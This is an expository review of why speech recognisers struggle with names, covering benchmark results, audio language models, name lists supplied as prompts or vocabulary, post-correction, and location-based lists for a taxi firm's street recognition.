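A model also has to connect the stored spelling to the sound. *Listen to the Latents* (2026) examined the internal state of a small speech model from IBM's Granite series just before it chose each piece of text. At the start of a name, that state differed more than usual from the patterns of the underlying text model. The paper proposes that this happens because a text model groups words by meaning rather than sound, which makes it poorly suited to choosing between "Carolyn" and "Karolyn". This is an interpretation of a pattern in one model, but it suggests why having both spellings stored may not be enough to choose the right one.

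A language model can't fully compensate for a weak encoder either. In *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR*, Mu, Shao and colleagues (2025) joined the encoder from a mid-sized Whisper model to a language model with 7 billion parameters and trained the combination on Chinese speech. Increasing the training data from 2,000 to 10,000 hours reduced the share of wrong characters from 13.9% to 11.3%. When they also fine-tuned the encoder on the same speech beforehand, the error rate fell to 8.2%. They didn't score names separately, but names probably depend on the encoder even more than other words do.

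### A test built to reward knowledge

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba created ContextASR-Bench to measure how much a language model's knowledge helps speech recognition. They used DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, to write conversational passages full of names and technical terms from medicine, engineering and other fields. They also used it to write dialogues about recent films, naming many actors and characters. Speech synthesisers then read the texts aloud in voices copied from 20,000 recordings of real people.

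Synthesisers sometimes mispronounce words, so the researchers checked each recording with two existing recognisers. They took the better of the two transcripts, converted it and the original text into phonemes, and rejected the recording if more than 3% of the phonemes were wrong. They then tried up to three more times with a different voice. The English part of the finished test has about 20,600 recordings, lasting 410 hours in total, with 175,000 names and terms.

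The table shows results on the English passages with a single speaker. None of the models received any hints about the subject or the names.

| Recogniser | Parameters | WER | NE-WER | NE-FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Large-v3 | 1.5 billion | 9.4% | 29.6% | 39.9% |
| FireRedASR without a language model | 1.1 billion | 13.7% | 48.9% | 69.1% |
| FireRedASR with a language model | 8.3 billion | 6.9% | 23.7% | 32.7% |
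| Qwen2-Audio | 8.4 billion | 13.6% | 39.0% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 5.4 billion | 6.2% | 20.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 10.1 billion | 5.6% | 16.1% | 21.3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 9.8 billion | 4.1% | 14.3% | 19.5% |

Kimi-Audio, an audio language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, made about half as many errors inside names as Whisper-Large-v3. But it also made less than half as many errors overall, so its advantage was no greater on names than on the rest of the text. It may have learned more names, or it may just be better at recognising this kind of speech.

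The two versions of FireRedASR make a closer comparison because they come from the same developers. The version with a language model made half as many errors inside names, but it is also more than seven times as large, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of size. FireRedASR is best known for its accuracy in Mandarin, and on the Mandarin passages the language model helped less, reducing NE-WER from 22.8% to 16.1%. The smaller version was probably weak in English, which left more room for improvement.

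The best sign that knowledge of names matters comes from Qwen2.5-Omni, which Alibaba makes in two sizes. (The 3B and 7B in their names count only the language model's parameters, while the table counts the whole system's.) On the single-speaker passages, the larger version made 22% fewer errors in names but only 10% fewer overall. On the film dialogues, it made 27% fewer errors in names, while its overall error rate barely changed, from 5.9% to 5.8%. In the OWLS models, by contrast, rare words and other words improved at about the same rate. A larger language model has probably learned the names of more actors and film characters, which helps little with ordinary words.

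A large language model doesn't guarantee accuracy on names, though. Qwen2-Audio did worse than Whisper-Large-v3 despite having more than five times as many parameters.

The test Wang and colleagues built probably favours audio language models. A language model chose many of the names, so other language models are likely to have learned them too. A typical single-speaker passage lasts 44 seconds and contains seven or eight names and terms, often from the same field. Each one is a clue to the others, which a short sentence with a single name, such as "I'm on Sloat", doesn't provide.

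The filter also affects the results, because it keeps a recording if the transcript from one of the two checking recognisers sounds almost right, even if it is misspelled. Passages with badly misheard names are therefore more likely to drop out. That leaves a test of clearly spoken names that are hard to spell, where knowledge from text should help most. But the filter still allows errors in 3% of the phonemes, perhaps a dozen in a 44-second passage, which is enough for two or three garbled names to get through.

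### Harder names and real speakers

Size helped less in a newer test with more difficult names. For *Think Before You Transcribe*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 9,136 real and synthetic recordings in English and Chinese. They kept a real recording only if Qwen3-ASR, a 1.7-billion-parameter recogniser, had transcribed most of it correctly but missed at least one name. With no list of names to help, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had an NE-WER of 45.2%, the 7B version 40.0%, and the newer Qwen3-Omni, with 30 billion parameters, 38.0%.

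The rates are high because the researchers picked recordings that a recogniser had already failed on. That choice may also hide some of the benefit of size, since the Qwen models come from the same company and could make the same mistakes. Qwen3-Omni also uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each piece of text, so the effective increase in size is smaller than the total suggests.

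Extra computation during transcription didn't help either. A version of Qwen3-Omni that writes out its reasoning before it answers had an NE-WER of 43.4%, compared with 38.0% for the version that transcribes directly. It produced about 890 tokens for a recording whose transcript needed 27. Reasoning can't recover a sound that the encoder has missed, and it gives the model more chances to produce a plausible but wrong name.

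Audiobooks and spontaneous speech give opposite answers about whether a large language model helps. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, compared Whisper with three audio language models on LibriSpeech, on recordings of company earnings calls and on YouTube videos. The table shows error rates on rare words, again without a list:

| Test | Whisper-Large-v2 (1.5 billion) | Qwen3-ASR (1.7 billion) | VibeVoice-ASR (9 billion) | Qwen3-Omni (30 billion) |
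|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, easier set | 23.3% | 17.2% | 22.5% | 11.7% |
| LibriSpeech, harder set | 36.9% | 31.5% | 41.5% | 23.0% |
| Earnings calls | 18.7% | 21.6% | 24.6% | 30.8% |
| YouTube | 48.1% | 56.8% | 60.2% | 51.6% |

Qwen3-Omni made half as many errors on rare words as Whisper on the easier audiobooks, but over 60% more on the earnings calls, where the rare words were people's names, acronyms, companies, products and places. Huber and Waibel suggest that audio language models need more varied training data to handle speech that isn't read aloud. Qwen3-Omni's overall error rate on the earnings calls was also higher, at 22.6% against Whisper's 13.5%, so its errors on names may be part of a wider problem.

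Its success on audiobooks may also come from memorization. LibriSpeech consists of readings of old books whose full text is freely available online, so a language model may well have trained on the sentences in the test. It could then predict the next surname from the memorized text, which it couldn't do for a stranger's address. Huber and Waibel didn't test for this, but they could by having people read passages from books published after the model's training ended.

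The YouTube test comes closest to showing how systems handle names that hardly anyone has written down, because each of its rare words occurred in only one video in the collection. All four systems got about half or more of these words wrong, although their overall error rates were between 5.8% and 9.6%.

A large model again did better on ordinary words than on names in conversations with learners of English. Husain and colleagues tested Qwen3-Omni, without fine-tuning, on their recordings from India. Its overall error rate was 7.1%, lower than Whisper's 9.6%, but it missed 23% of the names, slightly more than Whisper's 21%. The researchers' much smaller fine-tuned model missed 20%.

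## How much does it help to give the recogniser a list of possible names?

A short list of possible names that includes the right one can remove three quarters of a recogniser's errors on those names, if the recogniser makes good use of lists. Other recognisers gain much less, and some start writing listed names that nobody said.

A list can also help show why a recogniser gets a name wrong. If it misses "Sloat" only because it never learned the name, supplying the name should correct the error. If the error remains, the sound may be unclear, the pronunciation may not fit the spelling, or a similar name on the list may score higher. The recogniser may also be bad at using lists, which makes the best-known result on street names hard to interpret.

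### The San Francisco list

Zhou and colleagues repeated their San Francisco test with the models that accept a written prompt, Whisper and Phi-4. The general hint described earlier, that the user would give a location "via an address", barely changed accuracy. With a second prompt that named all 29 boulevards, accuracy averaged 76%.

Without a prompt, Whisper-Base got just over 50% of the names right and Whisper-Large about 73%. Accuracy rose with model size, so the five Whisper models can't have averaged more than about 64%. If Phi-4's accuracy was similar, the list removed at least a third of the errors. Even with the right name in the prompt, the models still got about one name in four wrong. Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty is in telling similar-sounding names apart.

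The way Whisper handles prompts weakens that conclusion. *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2023) describes the decoder's input as having a slot for "previous text", followed by a marker that starts the new transcript. A prompt goes into that slot. OpenAI's *Whisper prompting guide* explains that the slot is meant for the transcript of the preceding audio, and that Whisper imitates a prompt's style but doesn't follow instructions in it.

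Whisper therefore processes the list of boulevards as if someone had just said it. Names that came up a moment ago are more likely to come up again, so the list should raise their probability. But it doesn't restrict Whisper's output to the 29 names, so Whisper can still write "Bont".

The guide's examples show prompts solving an easier problem, which is choosing between spellings that sound the same. Whisper wrote two friends' names as "Amy" and "Sean", but when given the prompt "Friends: Aimee, Shawn" it used the spellings in the prompt. The prompt didn't have to outweigh any evidence in the audio. Such corrections would not have improved the score in the San Francisco test, because the scoring already accepted sound-alike spellings.

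Whisper sometimes gave better results with corrupted prompts than with correct ones in *Do Prompts Really Prompt?* (Yang, Huang and Lee, 2024), as *IndicContextEval* (Joshi, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) notes. But *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) cites an experiment on air traffic control in which prompts about the field roughly halved the word error rate of two Whisper models. Pilots and controllers use a small, fixed vocabulary, so a short prompt can cover much of what they say.

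Phi-4 is a better test of the list because it accepts instructions, but it is only one of the models in the 76% average. Researchers could test Whisper more strictly without a prompt. For each recording, they could have it calculate the probability of 29 complete sentences, from "I'm on Alemany" to "I'm on Washington", and take the most probable one as its answer. They could also divide each probability by the sentence's probability without the recording, so that a common word like "Washington" had no advantage over "Sloat". Whisper would then have to choose one of the 29 names, and the remaining errors would come from the sound or from a weak link between sound and spelling.

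### Adding names to the vocabulary

Sudo and colleagues trained a recogniser to use lists instead of relying on a prompt. They kept all the original parameters of OWSM and added a small network that turns each listed word into a temporary piece of vocabulary. It works in these steps:

1. The software splits each listed word into the usual fragments.
2. The added network converts the fragments into vectors and averages them, which gives one vector for the whole word.
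3. Each word on the list becomes a single new token. With 100 words, the vocabulary grows from 5,000 tokens to 5,100.
4. At every step of the transcript, the decoder scores the ordinary tokens as before. It scores each new token by how well the word's vector matches the decoder's current state.
5. The software converts all 5,100 scores into probabilities that add up to one, with a fixed weight that keeps the new tokens from winning too often or too rarely.
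6. If a listed word wins, the recogniser writes it whole, and the decoder uses the word's vector when it predicts what comes next.

The score in step 4 is

score(n) = (A u) · (B vₙ) / √d

where u is the decoder's state, vₙ is the vector for word n, A and B are tables of numbers learned in training, and d is the length of the vectors. The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

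With this method, the recogniser can choose "Sloat" as a whole word instead of having to choose "Sl" first. The transcript also takes fewer steps, which made transcription 7.5% faster on average. However, each name's vector comes from its spelling alone, so the method may help less with names like "Gough", which San Franciscans pronounce "Goff".

Sudo and colleagues trained the added network on 100 hours of audiobooks, with random lists of words from the transcripts. They then tested it on LibriSpeech and compared it with putting the list in a prompt. The table shows the error rate on rare words (B-WER) in the easier test set:

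| Recogniser | No list | List in a prompt | List added to the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWSM base (59 million parameters) | 15.5% | 14.8% | 3.9% |
| OWSM medium (0.9 billion) | 10.6% | 7.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-Audio (over 7 billion) | 8.4% | 6.8% | not tested |

Prompting hardly helped the smallest model and raised its overall word error rate from 3.9% to 4.4%. Two of the five Whisper models in the San Francisco test are about as small, with 39 and 74 million parameters. If prompting helps them just as little, they lowered the 76% average for a reason unrelated to similar-sounding streets.

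The added vocabulary removed three quarters of the smallest model's errors on rare words. The encoder had not changed, so it must already have captured enough of the sound in most of these cases. The method also worked on words that never occurred in the training data. So for clearly read audiobooks, most errors on rare words seem to come from the later stages, where the right spelling was missing or scored too low.

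The new version also introduced errors in other words. In the sentence about an alligator and a brahman, quoted earlier, it got both words right but changed "related", which the original model had transcribed correctly, to "relearned". The medium model's overall WER stayed at 2.6% although its errors on rare words fell by more than three quarters, so its errors on other words must have increased. Prompting caused fewer of these errors and lowered the medium model's overall WER to 2.2%.

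### Longer lists

Sudo and colleagues also varied the number of words on the list:

| Words on the list | Rare words, easier set | All words, easier set | Rare words, harder set | All words, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 15.5% | 3.9% | 32.2% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 3.4% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 3.8% | 16.7% | 9.2% |

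On the easier set, errors on rare words rose by three quarters as the list grew from 100 to 2,000 words. Sudo and colleagues think this is because a longer list contains more words that sound like the one spoken. Even the longest list still led to far fewer errors on rare words than no list.

The longest list barely improved accuracy over the text as a whole. If rare words make up a tenth of the text, as in the OWLS results on the same recordings, the error rate on all other words rose from about 2.6% without a list to 2.9% with 100 words and 3.5% with 2,000. Each extra token is another one the recogniser can wrongly output in place of an ordinary word. The longest list may still suit a taxi firm, which needs the street name right and can ignore an error in "I'm on".

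### A topic label or the exact names

ContextASR-Bench, the test with synthetic speech, also compares vague and precise hints. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba ran each audio language model with no hint, with a subject label (such as medicine), and with a list of exactly the names in the recording. The table shows the share of names the models failed to transcribe exactly (NE-FNR) in the English passages with one speaker.

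| Model | No hint | Subject label | Exact names | WER with exact names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 52.3% | 51.6% | 35.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 28.3% | 28.3% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 21.3% | 21.1% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 19.5% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 2.9% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 30.2% | 29.9% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Baichuan-Audio | 26.8% | 25.8% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

The subject label barely helped, much like the hint about an address in San Francisco. The film's title, a more specific hint, worked slightly better. It lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's error rate on the film dialogues from 20.5% to 18.4%, while the list of names lowered it to 9.2%. So telling a recogniser that the caller is in San Francisco might help more than telling it to expect an address, but probably not by much.

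Giving both sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni a list of the exact names nearly closed the gap between them. The smaller model's miss rate was 7 percentage points higher than the larger one's without a hint, but only 1 point higher with the list. This supports the idea that the larger model's advantage came mainly from having learned more names.

The Baichuan models' rates in the "exact names" column, the lowest of any model, are partly misleading. Wang and colleagues found that these models sometimes repeated the names in the prompt instead of transcribing the recording. The measure checks only whether each name appears in the transcript, so a program that ignored the audio and printed the list would score 0%. The problem shows up in the overall error rates, where Baichuan-Audio got 7.5% of words wrong and Kimi-Audio got 2.9%.

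A newer model, Qwen3-Omni, did much better with the same lists. *Think Before You Transcribe*, by Wang, Su and colleagues, reports that it missed only 0.3% of the names in these passages, with a WER of 1.1%. So a current model can write nearly all the names correctly when the speech is clear and the list contains only the right answers. When a caller names one street out of thousands, the speech is not clear and the list also contains thousands of wrong answers.

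### Lists that contain the wrong names

Wang, Su and colleagues also tested less helpful lists. They gave each model the same difficult recordings with no list, with exactly the right names, with a shortlist, and with a list of wrong names. A separate program made each shortlist by picking the 5, 10, 20 or 50 names that best matched the sound of the recording. For the list of wrong names, the researchers removed the right names from the shortlist and replaced them with the next-best matches, so the wrong names were plausible.

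| Model | Names missed: no list | Exact names | Shortlist (average) | Wrong names | WER: no list | WER: wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 45.9% | 29.3% | 30.5% | 46.8% | 7.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 46.4% | 13.2% | 22.6% | 43.2% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 44.2% | 10.3% | 17.2% | 42.2% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni with extra training | 40.4% | 3.4% | 12.9% | 40.0% | 6.2% | 6.3% |

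Qwen3-Omni missed one name in ten even when the list contained only the right names. Kimi-Audio missed almost three in ten, and its overall WER nearly doubled when the list had the wrong names. The shortlists, which usually included the right name, also raised Kimi-Audio's WER, to 10.3%. Both Qwen models in the table had about the same WER with the wrong names as with no list.

A recogniser can miss a listed name even when the sound was clear enough to identify it, as the last row shows. Wang, Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni to write a short description of the recording, mentioning only the listed names that fit the audio, before writing the transcript. Its misses with exact names fell from 10.3% to 3.4%. The training left the audio encoder unchanged, so the encoder had already captured enough of the sound in at least two thirds of the cases the original model missed.

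Training the model to use lists seems to have mattered most, more than the description itself. Another version, trained to use lists on the same task but without the description, missed 4.2%. If Whisper and Phi-4 similarly lack training with lists, some of the 24% of San Francisco names they missed may also be recoverable from the sound.

Qwen3-Omni missed more names with the shortlists than with exact names mainly because the right name was sometimes absent. Averaged over the four lengths, the shortlists contained about 84% of the names spoken. If the model missed 10.3% of those and 44.2% of the absent ones, its overall rate would be

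0.84 × 10.3% + 0.16 × 44.2% ≈ 15.7%

which is close to the 17.2% it actually missed. The extra names on the shortlists therefore seem to have done little harm to this model.

The test may make lists look somewhat more helpful than they are. The researchers used Qwen3-Omni, with the right names supplied, to find mistakes in the reference transcripts. They also checked the synthetic recordings with and without lists and removed those that seemed faulty. This may have removed some recordings in which even a good list didn't help.

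OpenAI gives a similar warning about unspoken names. Its current transcription model has a field for expected terms, which OpenAI's documentation describes as hints. OpenAI advises customers to include only relevant terms and to check whether the list makes the model transcribe words that nobody said.

### The spelling on the list

A list helps most when it contains the name exactly as the recogniser should write it. Joshi and colleagues tested this in eight Indian languages, with 56 hours of speech from 555 people talking or reading about professional subjects such as medicine and robotics. Each model received 20 to 30 terms from the speaker's field, some of which might not occur in the recording. The researchers wrote the terms once in English letters and once in the script of the spoken language, which they also wanted the transcript to use.

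| Model | Names wrong, no list | Names wrong, list in the language's own script |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe | 35.6% | about 24% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9% | 17.4% |
| Google's Gemma-3N | 35.5% | 26.9% |
| Sarvam Audio | 25.9% | about 22% |

The same terms in English letters gave results up to 11 percentage points worse. To use such a list, a model has to convert each English spelling into a sound and then write that sound in, say, Malayalam.

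American street lists can have a milder version of this problem. A database entry such as "LSD Fort Dearborn" may not help a recogniser when a caller says the road's full name. The firm would need to expand the abbreviations first, and perhaps add a respelling such as "Goff" that its software later changes back to "Gough".

Joshi and colleagues also supplied terms from an unrelated field, such as medical terms for a talk on robotics. This changed the WER of three of the models by less than one point, but raised Gemma-3N's from 38.7% to 48.0%. The relevant list helped Gemma-3N get more names right, but made its transcripts worse overall, because 13% of them contained severe repetitions or invented text.

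Sarvam Audio changed little whatever the prompt contained. That makes it safe from bad lists, but it also gained the least from good ones.

### Correcting the transcript afterwards

A list can also be used after the recogniser has finished. Trinh, He and Whitehill (2025) tested this in *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision*, using 17 hours of lectures from an MIT course on animal behaviour. They took the names from the lecture slides, which contained about 66% of the name words that the lecturer said.

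Whisper-Large-v3 first transcribed the lectures, and another program tagged the names in the transcript and on the slides. For each transcribed name, the software then looked for similar-sounding slide names of the same type, such as person or organisation. It compared sounds using Double Metaphone, a set of rules that reduces a word to a short code, mostly of consonants. A language model then used the matching names and the slide sentences around them to decide whether to replace the transcribed name.

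| Method of correction | Word error rate in names |
|---|---|
| None | 32.3% |
| Random choice among similar-sounding slide names | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the similar-sounding names | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the complete slides | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o with the complete slides | 30.6% |

Most of the improvement came from matching the sounds. Choosing at random among the matches removed 7 points of error, and letting the language model choose removed less than 3 more. The language model did prevent some bad replacements, such as "Margaret MIT" for the anthropologist Margaret Mead. Given the complete slides instead of a shortlist, GPT-4o-mini made the names much less accurate, and the larger GPT-4o improved them only slightly. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the long input led to invented text.

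The corrected names included Seitz and Lorenz, two researchers whose names Whisper had written as the similar-sounding "zaitz" and "lawrence". The method would probably help less with the San Francisco recordings, because Double Metaphone gives different codes to "Font" and "Bont", and to "Sloat" and "Sloan". It would mostly fix spellings like "Servantes" for Cervantes, which Zhou and colleagues had already counted as correct.

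The correction step also can't repair a name that no longer looks like a name. If the recogniser writes "a cool little" for Eccleshill, the tagging program has no name to mark. A looser rule for matching sounds would bring in more candidates, but the language model works only from text and can't check the recording to choose between them. Each correction with GPT-4o-mini also took about 1.2 seconds, which is fine for lectures but noticeable on the phone.

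### A whole city's streets

A large city has thousands of street names, which is too many for a Whisper prompt. Whisper uses only the last 224 tokens of the prompt and silently drops the rest. If a name and its comma take four tokens on average, 56 names fit. *Whisper: Courtside Edition* (2026) recommends keeping prompts compact and putting the most valuable words near the end.

Methods like the one by Sudo and colleagues can take the full list, but they become less accurate as the list grows. When they doubled the list from 1,000 to 2,000 words, the error rate on rare words rose by 1.2 points on the easier set and 2.2 on the harder one. If the increases continue to grow slowly, 4,000 names would give error rates of 8–9% and 19–20%. These are rough guesses for audiobooks. Error rates would be higher for callers with varied accents on a bad line, and a city's street names may resemble each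 other more than a random set of rare words does.

The obvious remedy is to shorten the list by location. Apple did this for Siri and described it in an article accompanying a 2018 conference paper, *Geographic Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*. At the time, Siri used an older kind of recogniser with a separate language model, which made its parts easy to swap. Apple divided most of the United States into 169 regions, each a group of neighbouring metropolitan areas, and built a small language model of local place names for each. The phone's location determined which model Siri used.

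The main language model contained phrases with a gap for a place, such as "directions to ___". In Apple's simplified example, that phrase has a probability of 0.5, and "Harvard University" has a probability of 0.4 among places in the Boston area. The probability of the whole request is therefore

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

A user in Boston and a user in Seattle could say the same phrase, but different names would fill the gap.

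Apple tested the system on the 1,000 most popular places in each of eight regions, leaving out big chains. In the San Francisco region, WER fell from 26.5% to 15.1%, and the relative reduction was between 42% and 48% in all eight regions. So a large share of the errors on local places came from the low probability that the general language model gave their names. WER on ordinary requests stayed at 6.2%, less than half the improved San Francisco rate. The test covered businesses and other places people search for, not streets.

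A region as large as the San Francisco Bay Area contains far more names than a short list, so Apple set each place's probability by how often people had searched for it. A taxi firm could weight streets by past bookings, so that the recogniser would choose a rarely requested street over a popular one only if the sound matched it clearly better.

A phone's location can narrow the list much further. Suppose a city has 2,000 street names spread evenly over 50 square miles. The area within a mile of the phone covers about 3 square miles and would contain about 125 names, plus some long streets that pass through it. In Sudo and colleagues' results, cutting the list from 2,000 words to 100 lowered the error rate on rare words from 6.9% to 3.9%.

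But a short list is more likely to leave out the right name. Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 3.9% on names that are on the short list, and 15.5%, the rate without any list, on names that aren't. If c is the share of callers whose street is on the short list, the short list beats the full one when

3.9% × c + 15.5% × (1 − c) < 6.9%

which requires c to be above about 74%. The threshold would be higher if the recogniser tended to replace a missing name with a listed one, as Kimi-Audio seems to.

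A pick-up address should usually meet that condition, because most people order a taxi to where they are. A destination often won't, and neither will the pick-up address when someone books for a relative across town. The firm could use the short list for the pick-up address and the full list, weighted by past bookings, for the destination. It could measure c from its records by comparing each caller's location with the address where the driver picked them up.
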